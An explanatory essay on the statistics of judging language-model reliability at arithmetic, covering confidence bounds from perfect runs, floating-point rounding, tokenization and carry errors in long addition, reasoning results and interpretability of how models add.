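# Why one correct answer from a language model does not show that it is reliable: arithmetic, rounding and unstated assumptions

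## What one correct answer can and cannot show

A large language model is a program that continues text. It reads and writes tokens, each of which may be a whole word, part of a word or, in a long number, one to three digits. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the surrounding software picks one and adds it to the text. With greedy decoding, or temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token. With other settings it draws a token at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Engineers don't build an adder into this process, so whatever the model can do with numbers comes from training.

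Suppose a user asks a language model for 4,827 + 3,695 and it correctly answers 8,522. This is decent evidence that the model can add, meaning that it can produce this answer and presumably some others like it. But it is very weak evidence that the model adds reliably, because that claim covers all the sums the user hasn't tried.

Capability and reliability scores differ widely when researchers measure both. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) for AI systems that write software, gives each system three attempts at each task. It defines capability as at least one success and reliability as three successes, and capability scores are two to three times as high as reliability scores. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave models twenty attempts at each of 507 office tasks, such as refunds and booking changes. Qwen3.8-27B, a model with downloadable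 weights, succeeded at least once on 89.35% of the tasks but succeeded every time on only 10.93%. The strongest model they tested, Claude Opus 5, succeeded on 66.50% of single attempts and completed 47.53% of the tasks correctly every time.

Rewording a question exposes a similar gap. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compares how often models are right on at least one paraphrase of a question with how often they are right on every paraphrase, and accuracy on the original wording falls between the two. Stronger models come closer to full consistency but don't reach it. None of these tasks is a four-digit sum, and current models are much better at four-digit sums than at refunds. The percentages therefore don't apply to such sums, but the distinction between being right once and being right every time still does.

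### Reliable at what?

A claim of reliability needs a task class, which is the set of all inputs that count as the same kind of problem, such as every pair of whole numbers that someone might add. If each number has at most ten digits, there are 10^20 ordered pairs, so nobody will check them all. The claim also needs a specification, which states in full what counts as a correct answer, including the number format, rounding rule and units. Reliability is how often a system is right across the task class under the conditions of use.

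For whole numbers, the specification is usually too obvious to need writing down. In other tasks, leaving it out can make a model look worse than it is. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, call a model reliable on a category of tasks if it always or nearly always answers correctly, provided that the questions are unambiguous and clearly defined. They checked fifteen popular benchmarks and found many questions that did not meet that condition. On SVAMP, a set of elementary word problems, about 75% of the apparent model errors came from questions with wrong answer keys or contradictory wording. Models still made real errors on the cleaned benchmarks, including on elementary problems, though the study covered only models from January 2025 or earlier.

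"Conditions of use" also needs a definition. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies an old definition from software engineering to language models, in which reliability is the probability of failure-free operation for a specified period in a specified environment. The environment is described by an operational profile, which is a probability distribution over the inputs that users actually supply. The same program can be reliable for one group of users and unreliable for another because the groups give it different inputs.

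Suppose a tester writes addition problems by drawing whole numbers uniformly from 0 up to ten billion. About 90% of the numbers will have ten digits, and only one in a million will have four digits or fewer. A test with 300 such pairs therefore mostly tests ten-digit addition. A bookkeeper who adds three-digit invoice amounts learns little from the score, and someone adding forty-digit numbers learns even less.

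### How much n correct answers support

Suppose the tester has chosen the task class and the profile, and draws n inputs at random from that profile. Let p be the model's true success rate. If the draws are independent, the chance that all n answers are correct is p^n.

To get a lower bound on p, look for success rates so low that a perfect run would have been a surprise. The usual cut-off for "surprise" is a 5% chance. Setting p^n = 0.05 and solving gives

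p = 0.05^(1/n).

If a model answers all n questions correctly, the 95% lower confidence bound on its success rate is 0.05^(1/n). Any success rate below this bound would have produced a perfect run less than 5% of the time. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the corresponding upper limit in medicine, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), for the rate of an adverse event when none of n patients has suffered it.

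For large n, 0.05^(1/n) is close to 1 − 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, which makes 0.05^(1/n) about e^(−3/n). Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

| Correct answers, no errors | Exact lower bound on success rate | 1 − 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | meaningless |
| 10 | 74.1% | 70% |
| 50 | 94.2% | 94% |
| 100 | 97.0% | 97% |
| 300 | 99.0% | 99% |
| 3,000 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

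The 5% in the top row means that a model with only 5% accuracy would still pass a one-question test one time in twenty, so passing can't exclude such a model at the usual standard of confidence. It is not an estimate of the model's accuracy. Showing 99.9% accuracy instead of 99% takes ten times as many correct answers without an error. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged the same arithmetic on surgeons, who were inclined to call a technique safe because nothing had gone wrong yet.

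The error bars usually reported with benchmark scores do not help when the only evidence is one correct answer. The standard formula estimates the uncertainty as √(q(1 − q)/n), where q is the observed share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. When every answer is correct, q is 1 and the formula gives zero, whether there was one question or a thousand. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that the interval then has zero width, which wrongly suggests certainty. The paper recommends the Wilson interval, an older formula for proportions, or a Bayesian interval.

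The simplest Bayesian version starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n correct answers, the probability that the true rate is below p is p^(n+1). The 95% lower bound after one success is therefore about 22%, compared with 5% from the formula above. After fifty successes, the two methods agree to within about a tenth of a percentage point. The bound after one answer depends heavily on the starting assumption because one answer contains little information.

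### When the bound does not apply

All of this assumes that the questions are drawn randomly and independently, which is rare in casual tests of language models. People try the sums that come to mind, such as those with round or short numbers, or examples they have seen in articles about language models failing at sums. A run of 300 correct answers on such questions supports a lower bound of about 99% on accuracy for questions chosen in that way, but gives no bound for the task class as a whole.

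Repeating a question can also mislead a tester. If a tester asks for 4,827 + 3,695 three hundred times under greedy decoding, the answers should all be the same (with some exceptions that depend on hardware), so the tester has one observation rather than 300. With random sampling, the repeats measure how consistently the model answers that one sum.

Arithmetic errors also tend to cluster on particular kinds of input. In long addition, they occur mostly around the carries. Vendrow and colleagues found another example in the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was asked how many six-seat buses a school needs for 67 classrooms of 66 students. The model correctly calculated that 4,422 ÷ 6 = 737, but then said that there can't be a fraction of a bus and rounded up to 738, even though 737 is a whole number. When the researchers generated more problems of this form, the mistake was more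 common for answers with few divisors, such as 737 (11 × 67), and it appeared 20% of the time when the answer was prime. Someone writing a test by hand would be unlikely to include enough prime answers to reveal this pattern.

The office tasks of Li and colleagues allow a rough check on how strongly successes can cluster on particular tasks. If Claude Opus 5 had the same 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would succeed in all twenty runs on about 0.03% of them. It actually did so on 47.53%. The average therefore combines many tasks on which the model practically always succeeds with others on which it often or always fails. This is why twenty successes on one task are poor evidence about how the model will do on a different task, even though they are good evidence about the task tested.

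Drawing questions at random from the whole class makes them independent, as long as the tester draws each one separately. Filling in one template fifty ways does not give fifty independent draws. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with grouped questions and found that on small tests, even the standard correction for grouping gives intervals that miss the true value too often. Independence can also fail in a long conversation, where an early slip can affect everything after it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore restrict their method to questions that each start in a fresh session.

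### An exact adder against one that is right 90% of the time

A lower bound shows how bad the model could still be. Users often want to know something more specific, such as whether the model carries out addition properly or just gets most sums right. One can compare these two hypotheses directly by treating the first as an exact adder, which is right every time, and the second as an approximate adder, which is right on 90% of random sums.

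The exact adder answers correctly with probability 1 and the approximate one with probability 0.9, so one correct answer favours the exact adder by 1/0.9, or about 1.11 to 1. Someone who began at even odds would move from 50% to about 53%. The ratios multiply, so fifty correct answers in a row favour the exact adder by (1/0.9)^50, or about 194 to 1. Someone who began at 99 to 1 against the exact adder would then be at roughly 2 to 1 in favour of it.

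An exact adder never makes an error, so a single error shows that the model is not one, no matter how many correct answers came before. The model could still be right 99.99% of the time, which may well be enough for the user's purpose.

How strongly a run of correct answers favours a perfect adder depends heavily on the alternative. Against an adder that is right 99% of the time, 50 correct answers in a row give odds of only 1.65 to 1 in favour of the perfect one, and 300 give about 20 to 1. Against an adder that is right 99.9% of the time, even 300 give only 1.35 to 1. Fairly few tests of this kind can therefore distinguish a good adder from a mediocre one, but even hundreds barely help to distinguish a perfect adder from a very good one.

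People reasonably trust a pocket calculator after a few correct answers, without trying 300 random sums, because they know how it works. The same simple circuit handles every column and passes on the carry, so a fault would spoil a large share of all sums. The only plausible possibilities are that the calculator works as designed or that it is broken. If a broken calculator would give the right four-digit answer one time in 10,000, a correct answer is 10,000 times as likely from a working calculator as from a broken one. Almost all of that confidence comes from knowing the mechanism. The test sum only confirms that this particular calculator has a charged battery and a working display.

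Knowledge of the mechanism also applies more widely than a measured failure rate, which holds only for the mix of inputs that produced it. A good argument that a design contains no faults holds for any mix. We can make such an argument about a language model's addition only as far as someone has worked out how the model adds.

Weaker background knowledge is also relevant. A user may know that a current model and its close relatives have handled short sums well for years, and should then start from better than even odds that it will get one right. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue for using such information openly when no failure has yet been observed. It is hard to judge how far a record on short sums applies to long ones.

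### Sums with more than one right answer

So far, "correct" has had only one meaning. With decimals that stops being true, because most computers do not store most decimals exactly.

A floating-point number is stored in a fixed number of bits as a sign, a significand (its leading digits) and an exponent. Its value is the significand times 2 raised to the exponent. The common 64-bit format, double precision, holds 53 significant binary digits. As a result, the numbers it can represent between 2^e and the next power of two are exactly 2^(e−52) apart, so the gaps widen as numbers get larger (Mirzaei, 2024, *Fundamentals of Computing*).

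A result that falls between two representable numbers has to be rounded to one of them. Rounding rules choose the nearer number, but they differ when the result is exactly halfway. When rounding to whole numbers, for example, half up rounds 2.5 to 3, while half to even rounds it to 2. Floating-point hardware normally uses half to even, which in binary means choosing the neighbour whose last bit is 0 when there is a tie.

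In the first example, 0.5 + 0.25, both numbers are powers of two (1/2 and 1/4), and their sum is 0.11 in binary. All three numbers fit within 53 binary digits, so the computer doesn't need to round and returns exactly 0.75.

The error in 0.1 + 0.2 starts before the addition, because 1/10 is a repeating fraction in binary, as 1/3 is in decimal. *Floating-Point Arithmetic*, part of the manual for the Python programming language, gives the value stored for 0.1 as 3602879701896397 / 2^55, which is slightly more than 0.1. The stored value of 0.2 is exactly twice that, so the two add up to 10808639105689191 / 2^55. This sum lies between 1/4 and 1/2, where stored values are 2^(−54) apart, and it equals 5404319552844595.5 steps of that size. Because it is exactly halfway between two stored values, it is rounded to the even number of steps. The result is 5404319552844596 / 2^54, which Python prints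 as 0.30000000000000004. The stored value of 0.3 is one step lower, so Python reports that 0.1 + 0.2 and 0.3 are not equal. If the tie had been rounded down, Python would have printed 0.3.

Large whole numbers can also be rounded. At 2^53, which is 9,007,199,254,740,992, the spacing between double-precision numbers becomes 2, so 2^53 + 1 falls exactly between 2^53 and 2^53 + 2. Rounding half to even chooses the one whose binary significand ends in 0, so adding 1 to 2^53 gives 2^53.

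| Sum | Exact arithmetic | Double precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 + 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 + 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.30000000000000004 |
| 2^53 + 1 | 9,007,199,254,740,993 | 9,007,199,254,740,992 |

Which column is right depends on the specification. The correct answer is 0.3 for someone adding prices, but 0.30000000000000004 for someone who asks what Python prints for `0.1 + 0.2`. Python's ordinary decimals give the results in the right-hand column, while its modules for decimal and fractional arithmetic give those in the middle column in these cases. Its `isclose` function accepts any two values within a small tolerance, so both answers to 0.1 + 0.2 pass. Specifying "floating point" is not enough either, because the result also depends on the format. The significand in the 32-bit format, FP32, has only 24 binary digits, so adding 1 already has no effect at 2^24, or 16,777,216, whereas double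 precision gets that sum right.

A model that answers 0.75 to 0.5 + 0.25 is therefore correct under either specification, so the tester can't tell which one it was following.

These discrepancies are tiny (about one part in 2^53 per operation in double precision, according to the Python documentation) and harmless for most purposes, but they can add up. Mirzaei describes the failure of an American Patriot missile battery in Saudi Arabia in February 1991. Its clock counted tenths of a second, and the software converted the count to seconds by multiplying it by a 24-bit approximation of 1/10. The error in the result grew with the count. The battery missed an incoming missile, which killed 28 soldiers. A check soon after the clock was switched on would have found only a negligible error.

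### Hidden assumptions in x + x == 2*x

A simple sum relies on more assumptions than number format. Gwern Branwen's *On the Unreliability of Programs* collects dozens more from a single line of code, `x + x == 2*x`, which tests whether x plus x equals twice x. This is true for every x in algebra, but in a running program it can go wrong in ways that fall fairly well into four groups: representation, convention, context and machine.

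Representation is the form in which x is stored. In JavaScript, x might be the text "1" rather than the number 1. Then `2*x` converts it to a number and gives 2, while `x + x` joins the two pieces of text and gives "11". Or x might be an integer with a fixed number of bits. With 32 bits and wrap-around, doubling 1,500,000,000 gives −1,294,967,296. Both sides of the test produce that same wrong number, so the test passes. In ordinary binary floating point, the two sides are equal even for very large or very small values, contrary to Gwern's suspicion that they would usually differ. Doubling a number only raises its exponent by one (or shifts its digits, for the very smallest numbers), and if the result is too large, both sides become infinity. The exception is the special value "not a number", which does not equal even itself. For a language model, representation includes how the software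 splits a long number into tokens.

Some unstated assumptions are conventions about what the symbols mean. A programmer can redefine `+` or `==` in many languages, and `==` may compare the values of two objects or check whether they are the same object in memory. Order of operations is also a convention. In C, if `x` is defined as shorthand for the text `1+1`, then `x+x` expands to `1+1+1+1`, which is 4, but `2*x` expands to `2*1+1`, which is 3. Outside programming, conventions include the rounding rule, the units and whether the comma in "1,234" separates thousands or marks the decimal.

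By context I mean nothing more exotic than the rest of the program:

 another thread may change x halfway through the comparison, x may never have received a value at all, or the programmer may be running an old copy of the code. Failures of this sort are hard to reproduce, since they can depend on what other programs on the same computer happen to be doing, a difficulty that *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* describes for software in general. A language model's context is the text around the question. A sum on its own and the same sum at the end of a long spreadsheet discussion are different inputs.

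Hardware can also cause errors. Memory chips fail, cosmic rays flip bits, and some processor cores in large data centres occasionally add or multiply incorrectly. For several years, the software that builds Gwern's website crashed now and then in old, apparently correct code. The cause was a bad memory chip that ordinary use of the computer did not strain enough to reveal. Gwern concludes that no one should give trillion-to-one odds that a line of code will run correctly. By the rule of three, supporting such odds with tests alone would take about three trillion trials without a failure. A language model's output can vary even when no part is faulty, because different hardware may add the same floating-point numbers in a different order and get a slightly different total, which is sometimes enough to change the next token.

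## Adding two long whole numbers

Any two whole numbers have exactly one correct sum, and the method taught at school finds it however long the numbers are. Someone who has learned the method properly needs more steps to add thirty-digit numbers than three-digit ones, but no step is harder. Language models have not extended addition to longer numbers in this way.

The most detailed evidence comes from *AI-rithmetic*, by Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google (2026). For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they drew 100 random pairs of numbers, both exactly that long, for a total of 10,000 sums per model. The prompt was "What is A + B? Write just the answer." They tried several other wordings, but none gave significantly better accuracy.

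They tested three Google models (Gemma 3 27B and the Pro and Flash versions of Gemini 2.5), two from OpenAI (GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. They also tested a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code, which is covered later with the other tools. All came out in 2025 or earlier. The paper doesn't state how much reasoning the models could do before answering. They were told to give only the answer, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can work through intermediate steps that users don't see.

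The grading was mostly lenient. A script removed all commas from the reply, picked out the string of digits closest to the true sum, and marked the reply correct if the two matched exactly. If the true sum was 1234, the reply "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999" would have passed. However, a correct sum written with a space, such as "1 234", would have failed.

The accuracy of every model without code execution fell well below 100% as the numbers grew. Most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits, and beyond 50 digits they were especially far from a pocket calculator's accuracy. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones.

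Accuracy declined unevenly, and models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on shorter ones. Some of this unevenness is noise. With 100 sums per length and a true accuracy of 80%, the measured figure will typically be off by about four percentage points. But part of it follows a regular pattern related to how the software splits up the digits.

### Shifted numbers and faulty carries

Most of the wrong answers are of two types. In a misalignment error, the model adds the right digits in the wrong columns. For example, the correct answer to 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but if the model shifts the second number one place to the right, it gets 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted a wrong answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched the sum produced by a shift of up to ten places in either direction. A random string of digits would match only about 0.002%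 of the time, so few errors can have been labelled misaligned by chance.

The other common error is a wrong or missing carry. A close carry is a column whose digits, together with any carry from the right, add up to 9 or 10. In 352 + 243 = 595, the middle column adds up to 9, so there is nothing to carry. A model that carries anyway gets 695. In 352 + 253 = 605, the middle column adds up to 10, and a model that omits the carry gets 505.

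These columns are awkward for a system that writes its answer from left to right, because the carries come from the other end. Compare 3,456 + 4,543 = 7,999 with 3,456 + 4,544 = 8,000. The last digit of the second number has changed by one, and every digit of the answer is different. To write the first digit correctly, the model must already have worked out what happens in the last column. (How models do this internally is the subject of the next section.)

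| Model | Errors that fit one of the two types | Digits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | one |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | up to three |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | up to three |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | up to three |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | one |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | one |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close-carry errors. When GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were wrong, they had mostly misaligned the numbers, though more than a third of GPT-5's errors fit neither type. Some models also produced what Bie and colleagues call runaway answers, which were at least 1.5 times as long as the true sum and occasionally ran to thousands of digits.

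A random error is more likely to fit the close-carry label than the misalignment label. The close-carry label applies when the first wrong digit is one too high and the column to its right adds up to 9, or when the digit is one too low and that column adds up to 10. Roughly one column in ten adds up to 9, and about as many add up to 10, so about a tenth of random off-by-one slips would get the label. The real errors were much more concentrated, with these two combinations far more frequent than any other pairing of digit error and column sum.

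Users can notice a misaligned answer more easily than a faulty carry. Misalignment makes the answer wrong within the first few digits, so a rough estimate of the leading digits will usually reveal it. A single faulty carry in the middle of a sixty-digit answer typically changes one digit, which a rough estimate will not catch.

The sum from the beginning, 4,827 + 3,695, contains no close carry. Its columns, including carries, add up to 12, 12, 15 and 8. A model that got every close carry wrong could still have given the correct answer, 8,522.

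### How the digits are cut into tokens

GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, particularly for long numbers. Its tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) groups digits in threes from the left, so numbers of any other length end in a one- or two-digit token. For example, 12345678 becomes 123, 456 and 78.

The misalignment errors of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 also rose and fell with a period of three. GPT-4o is known to use three-digit tokens, and Bie and colleagues inferred that Claude does too, because the count from Anthropic's token-counting service goes up by one for every three digits. They found no such period in the Gemini and Gemma models, which appear to use one token per digit. The most common shift was also one token long in each case, which is three places for GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 and one place for the Gemini and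 Gemma models.

The models with one-digit tokens tended to make more misalignment errors overall. Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may help keep numbers aligned, and that mixing tokens of different lengths removes some of this benefit. I wouldn't put much weight on that explanation, or on the conclusion that models should read one digit at a time, because these models come from different companies and differ in much more than their tokenizers.

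An older study could at least vary the tokens while keeping the model fixed. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, worked with the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using numbers of seven to nine digits, greedy decoding and eight solved examples in the prompt. They couldn't change the tokenizer, but they could put commas into the numbers, which forces it to group the digits from the right:

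| | First number | Second number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without commas | 830 208 0 | 352 945 6 | 118 315 36 |
| With commas | 8 302 080 | 3 529 456 | 11 831 536 |

With commas, the last token of the answer covers the same three columns as the last token of each number being added. Without them, the answer's tokens cover different columns from the question's tokens. Commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Other separators, such as # or $, worked about as well, so the familiar look of commas was not the main reason for the improvement. Giving the model extra tokens without regrouping the digits did not help.

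Nearly all of GPT-3.5's errors came from sums with more digits than either number being added, as in the table. On those sums its accuracy without commas was 8.25%, and its wrong answers almost always had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. On sums with no extra digit, it missed only 56 out of 900. A tester who happened to choose numbers whose sums had no extra digit would have thought GPT-3.5 fairly good at adding long numbers.

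The effect that Singh and Strouse found can't be quite the same as GPT-5's higher accuracy on numbers whose length is a multiple of three. An extra digit at the front of the answer misaligns the digit groups whatever the length of the original numbers, so it doesn't explain why every third length is better. Their effect also weakened in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and grew again in GPT-4 Turbo. In both studies, though, the way the numbers were written affected accuracy even when the arithmetic was no harder.

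They also agree less about carries than one might expect. GPT-3.5's accuracy did not depend on how many carries a sum required, which suggests that ordinary carries do not make a sum difficult. Few errors remained outside the spill-over cases. Nearly all of them were off by one, and nearly all of those were in the last digit of a token.

### From one close carry to fifteen

Suppose a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, independently of the others, and makes no other mistakes. The chance that it gets a sum with n close carries right is then

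(1 − p)^n.

If the model has a 1% chance of error at each close carry (p = 1%), it has a 99% chance of answering correctly when a sum has one close carry, and a 0.99^15, or 86%, chance when it has fifteen. Bie and colleagues credit this formula to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who in 2023 applied it to text generated by language models in general.

To test it, they selected the sums with exactly fifteen close carries, which typically had about 75 digits, and dropped those on which the model had made some other kind of error. If errors are independent and p is the chance of missing a close carry, the chance of getting exactly i close carries right before the first mistake is p(1 − p)^i. They set p for each model to match its overall error rate on these sums, then compared the formula with where the first errors occurred. The fit was often close, and closest for Gemma 3 27B. The clearest departure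 was at the right-hand end of the answer, where several models were less likely to miss the final close carry than the formula predicts. This matches a general improvement on the lowest digits.

We can also use the formula to calculate how accuracy should fall with length. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, ten add up to 9, nine add up to 10 and nine add up to 8. A column with no incoming carry is a close carry if its digits add up to 9 or 10, as 19 pairs do. With an incoming carry, the digits must add up to 8 or 9, which is also true of 19 pairs. Each column of a random sum therefore has a 19% chance of being a close carry, regardless of the columns to its right. (The leading digits, which can't be zero, change this very slightly.) The model gets any one column right with probability 1 − 0.19p, and all d columns right with probability (1 − 0.19p)^d.

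| Digits | Average number of close carries | Chance of a correct sum if p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 99.2% |
| 20 | 3.8 | 96.3% |
| 100 | 19 | 82.7% |
| 300 | 57 | 56.5% |
| 1,000 | 190 | 14.9% |

Every row describes the same model, with the same accuracy on each column of digits. It would get a perfect score on a test of fifty random four-digit sums 68% of the time, but someone who tested it on thousand-digit sums would conclude that it can't add.

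By the same arithmetic, a good score on short sums is only weak evidence about long ones. Under the rule in the previous section, 300 correct answers out of 300 give a lower bound of 99% on the success rate. If the numbers had four digits and errors are equally likely in every column, that lower bound falls to 0.99^25, or 78%, for hundred-digit numbers and to about 8% for thousand-digit numbers.

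### When the error rate itself depends on length

Even that calculation is too optimistic if the error rate per column grows with the length of the sum, as it apparently does. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave models repetitive tasks of increasing length, including addition, without access to tools. A constant error rate per step should make accuracy fall exponentially, but the data ruled this out for all 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed close to perfect for short inputs and then fell faster than exponentially.

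For addition, they estimated the length at which each model gets half the sums right:

| Model | Digits at which accuracy reaches 50% |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 344 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 244 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79 |
| Grok 4 | 73 |

These models are all from 2025. If the error rate per digit were constant, a model whose accuracy falls to 50% at 344 digits would be 71% accurate at 172 digits. Measured accuracy generally falls more slowly than this at first and faster later, so extrapolating from short sums tends to overestimate accuracy on long ones.

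I don't think this necessarily contradicts the independent-error model. Bie and colleagues compared sums that all had fifteen close carries and fitted p to those sums. Their test can show that errors within a sum of about 75 digits are roughly independent, but not that p would be the same in a sum of 20 or 300 digits. Hou and colleagues varied the length and counted every kind of error, including misalignment, which is not an error in any single column. Both results could hold if a model's mistakes are scattered roughly at random within a sum but become more frequent when the sum is longer.

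### Sums that random tests leave out

Success on short sums can carry over to longer ones. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (Rivadeneira Quintero, 2026), an AI agent wrote new components for addition directly into two small open models, without training them. It did this in ten separate sessions, and could run the models only on numbers of up to 12 digits. All ten modified models then got every sum right in a test of 3,000 random sums with up to 30 digits. However, a test can also fail to cover things other than length.

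But the agent reported a weakness in all ten in its own notes. They could follow a carry only over a limited distance, so a run of five to eight neighbouring columns whose digits add up to 9 could make them fail. A run of five turns up in only about one in 4,000 random thirty-digit sums, and a run of eight in about one in five million, so the test would probably have produced the same perfect score with or without the flaw.

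These runs are much more common in sums with a round total. Two whole numbers that add up to exactly a million always contain a run of five, unless they end in zero. In 654,321 + 345,679 = 1,000,000, the digits of the last column add up to 10 and those of every other column add up to 9, so all six columns are close carries once the incoming carries are added. A clerk who checks whether two payments add up to exactly a million may well be testing this hard case, which hardly ever comes up in a random test. If p is 1%, the model has a 94% chance of getting this sum right, compared with 99% for an average six-digit sum.

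### Written reasoning and the models of late 2026

Models that write out intermediate steps, a technique called chain of thought, can in principle do long addition the way people do on paper. Whether this helps depends a lot on the model and the steps. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports results for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, with its built-in reasoning mode turned off. On random 35-digit sums, it got 26% right when asked for the answer directly and only 14% with an ordinary chain of thought. A prompt that made it process one column at a time, passing along the remaining digits and the carry, raised accuracy to 39%. For the other models tested, the column-by-column prompt was almost always worse than the better of the two simpler prompts.

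A small model can also fail while working through the steps. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on sums of two, four and six digits. Written reasoning raised its accuracy by 6.2 percentage points, but that figure covers only problems where the model finished its reply both with and without the reasoning. On six-digit sums, it often kept writing without reaching an answer.

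In larger models, built-in reasoning seems to help mainly with longer numbers. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) compared Gemini 3 with minimal and high reasoning on a mixture of number tasks that included addition. High reasoning raised accuracy on longer numbers from 63.4% to 85.0%, but lowered it on shorter numbers from 92.5% to 86.4% and used 21 times as many tokens.

The most recent addition scores are from *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026), which tested current models on 31 October 2026. Each model was given 20 sums at each of five lengths, with reasoning set to high and a limit of 32,768 tokens per reply. The table shows how many sums the three frontier models and two open-weight models got right.

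| Model | 10 digits | 30 digits | 100 digits | 300 digits | 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

This is a large improvement on the 2025 models. In the Google study, the accuracy of every model without code had fallen clearly below 100% by a hundred digits, while the three frontier models here made no errors at that length. The two studies used different settings, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to better models and how much to the generous amount of reasoning allowed.

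Twenty sums per length is also a small test. Getting all twenty right gives a lower bound of 86% on the success rate at that length, and getting all sixty right over the first three lengths gives a lower bound of 95% for that mix of lengths. GPT-6.1 Sol got one more sum right at 1,000 digits than at 300, which is too small a difference to show that it does better at 1,000.

Some of these failures are easier for users to notice than others. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 made seven errors between them, all of them complete answers that were well within the token limit and showed no sign of being wrong. Gemini 4 Argon ran out of tokens in 9 of its 13 failures, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 17 of its 18 failures at 1,000 digits. In those cases a user can see that the answer is missing, and a higher limit might have produced a correct one.

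Close carries are unlikely to be the only source of error. The seven wrong answers from the two leading models differed from the true sum in 1 to 637 digits. One faulty carry can explain a single wrong digit, but hundreds of wrong digits look more like the model skipped a digit or copied one twice. Mohsenvand did not sort the errors by type. If close carries were the only source, Claude Opus 5.5's 17 correct answers out of 20 at 1,000 digits would correspond to fewer than one mistake per thousand close carries.

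Longer tests would give better evidence about longer sums, but no length of test is sufficient for a model that reasons in writing. Mohsenvand proved this in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The proof constructs a family of models that look up each step correctly but are also slightly influenced by everything they have written so far, and this influence grows as the text gets longer. For any finite set of tests, some member of the family passes all of them and then fails on a longer input. Nobody has shown that real models have this flaw, but passing tests can't rule it out.

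The argument depends on each step having access to the earlier ones. Mohsenvand removed that access from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, by showing it only a carry and two digits at a time, while an ordinary program moved it from column to column. The carry is either present or absent, and each of the two digit positions is blank or holds one of ten digits, which makes 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 possible inputs. After training on these, the model handled all 242 correctly. Sums of any length are made up entirely of these inputs, and the model got all 100 sums in the comparison right. Before the training, and without the program, the same model had got none of them right, even at ten digits.

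## How a model works out a sum internally

Mohsenvand's small model had a program to guide its addition. A model without one uses steps that it learned in training and that nobody wrote down. A few correct answers from such a model are as convincing as a pocket calculator's only if these steps form one general procedure rather than a set of shortcuts that work for most sums.

Researchers look for the steps in the calculation inside the model. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes the list through several dozen layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a block of artificial neurons called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the information at each token. The activations at the last token, often an equals sign, determine the probabilities for the next token.

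Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from the model's activations, such as the last digit of the sum. A successful probe shows only that the activations contain this information. To test whether the model uses it, researchers can overwrite activations partway through the computation and see whether the answer changes.

### Two routes to 36 + 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Single neurons tend to serve several unrelated purposes, so the team trained a substitute for the model's MLPs that is easier to interpret, built from 30 million "features" that each respond to a narrow kind of input. They diagrammed which features influenced which on a given prompt, then tested the diagrams by suppressing or swapping features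 in the original model.

For 36 + 59, the diagram shows two parallel routes. One estimates the size of the answer: a feature for adding something near 57 feeds another for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92. The other route works out the last digit exactly. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a feature for that combination, which promotes sums ending in 5. This step resembles a lookup in a memorised table of one-digit sums.

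The two routes then combine. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, and the one closest to 92 is 95, so the size estimate only needs to be less than 5 away from the true sum. An estimate of 89 would presumably have led to 85, which has the right last digit but a tens digit that is one too low. To someone who sees only the answer, that would look like a forgotten carry, although neither route has a separate carrying step.

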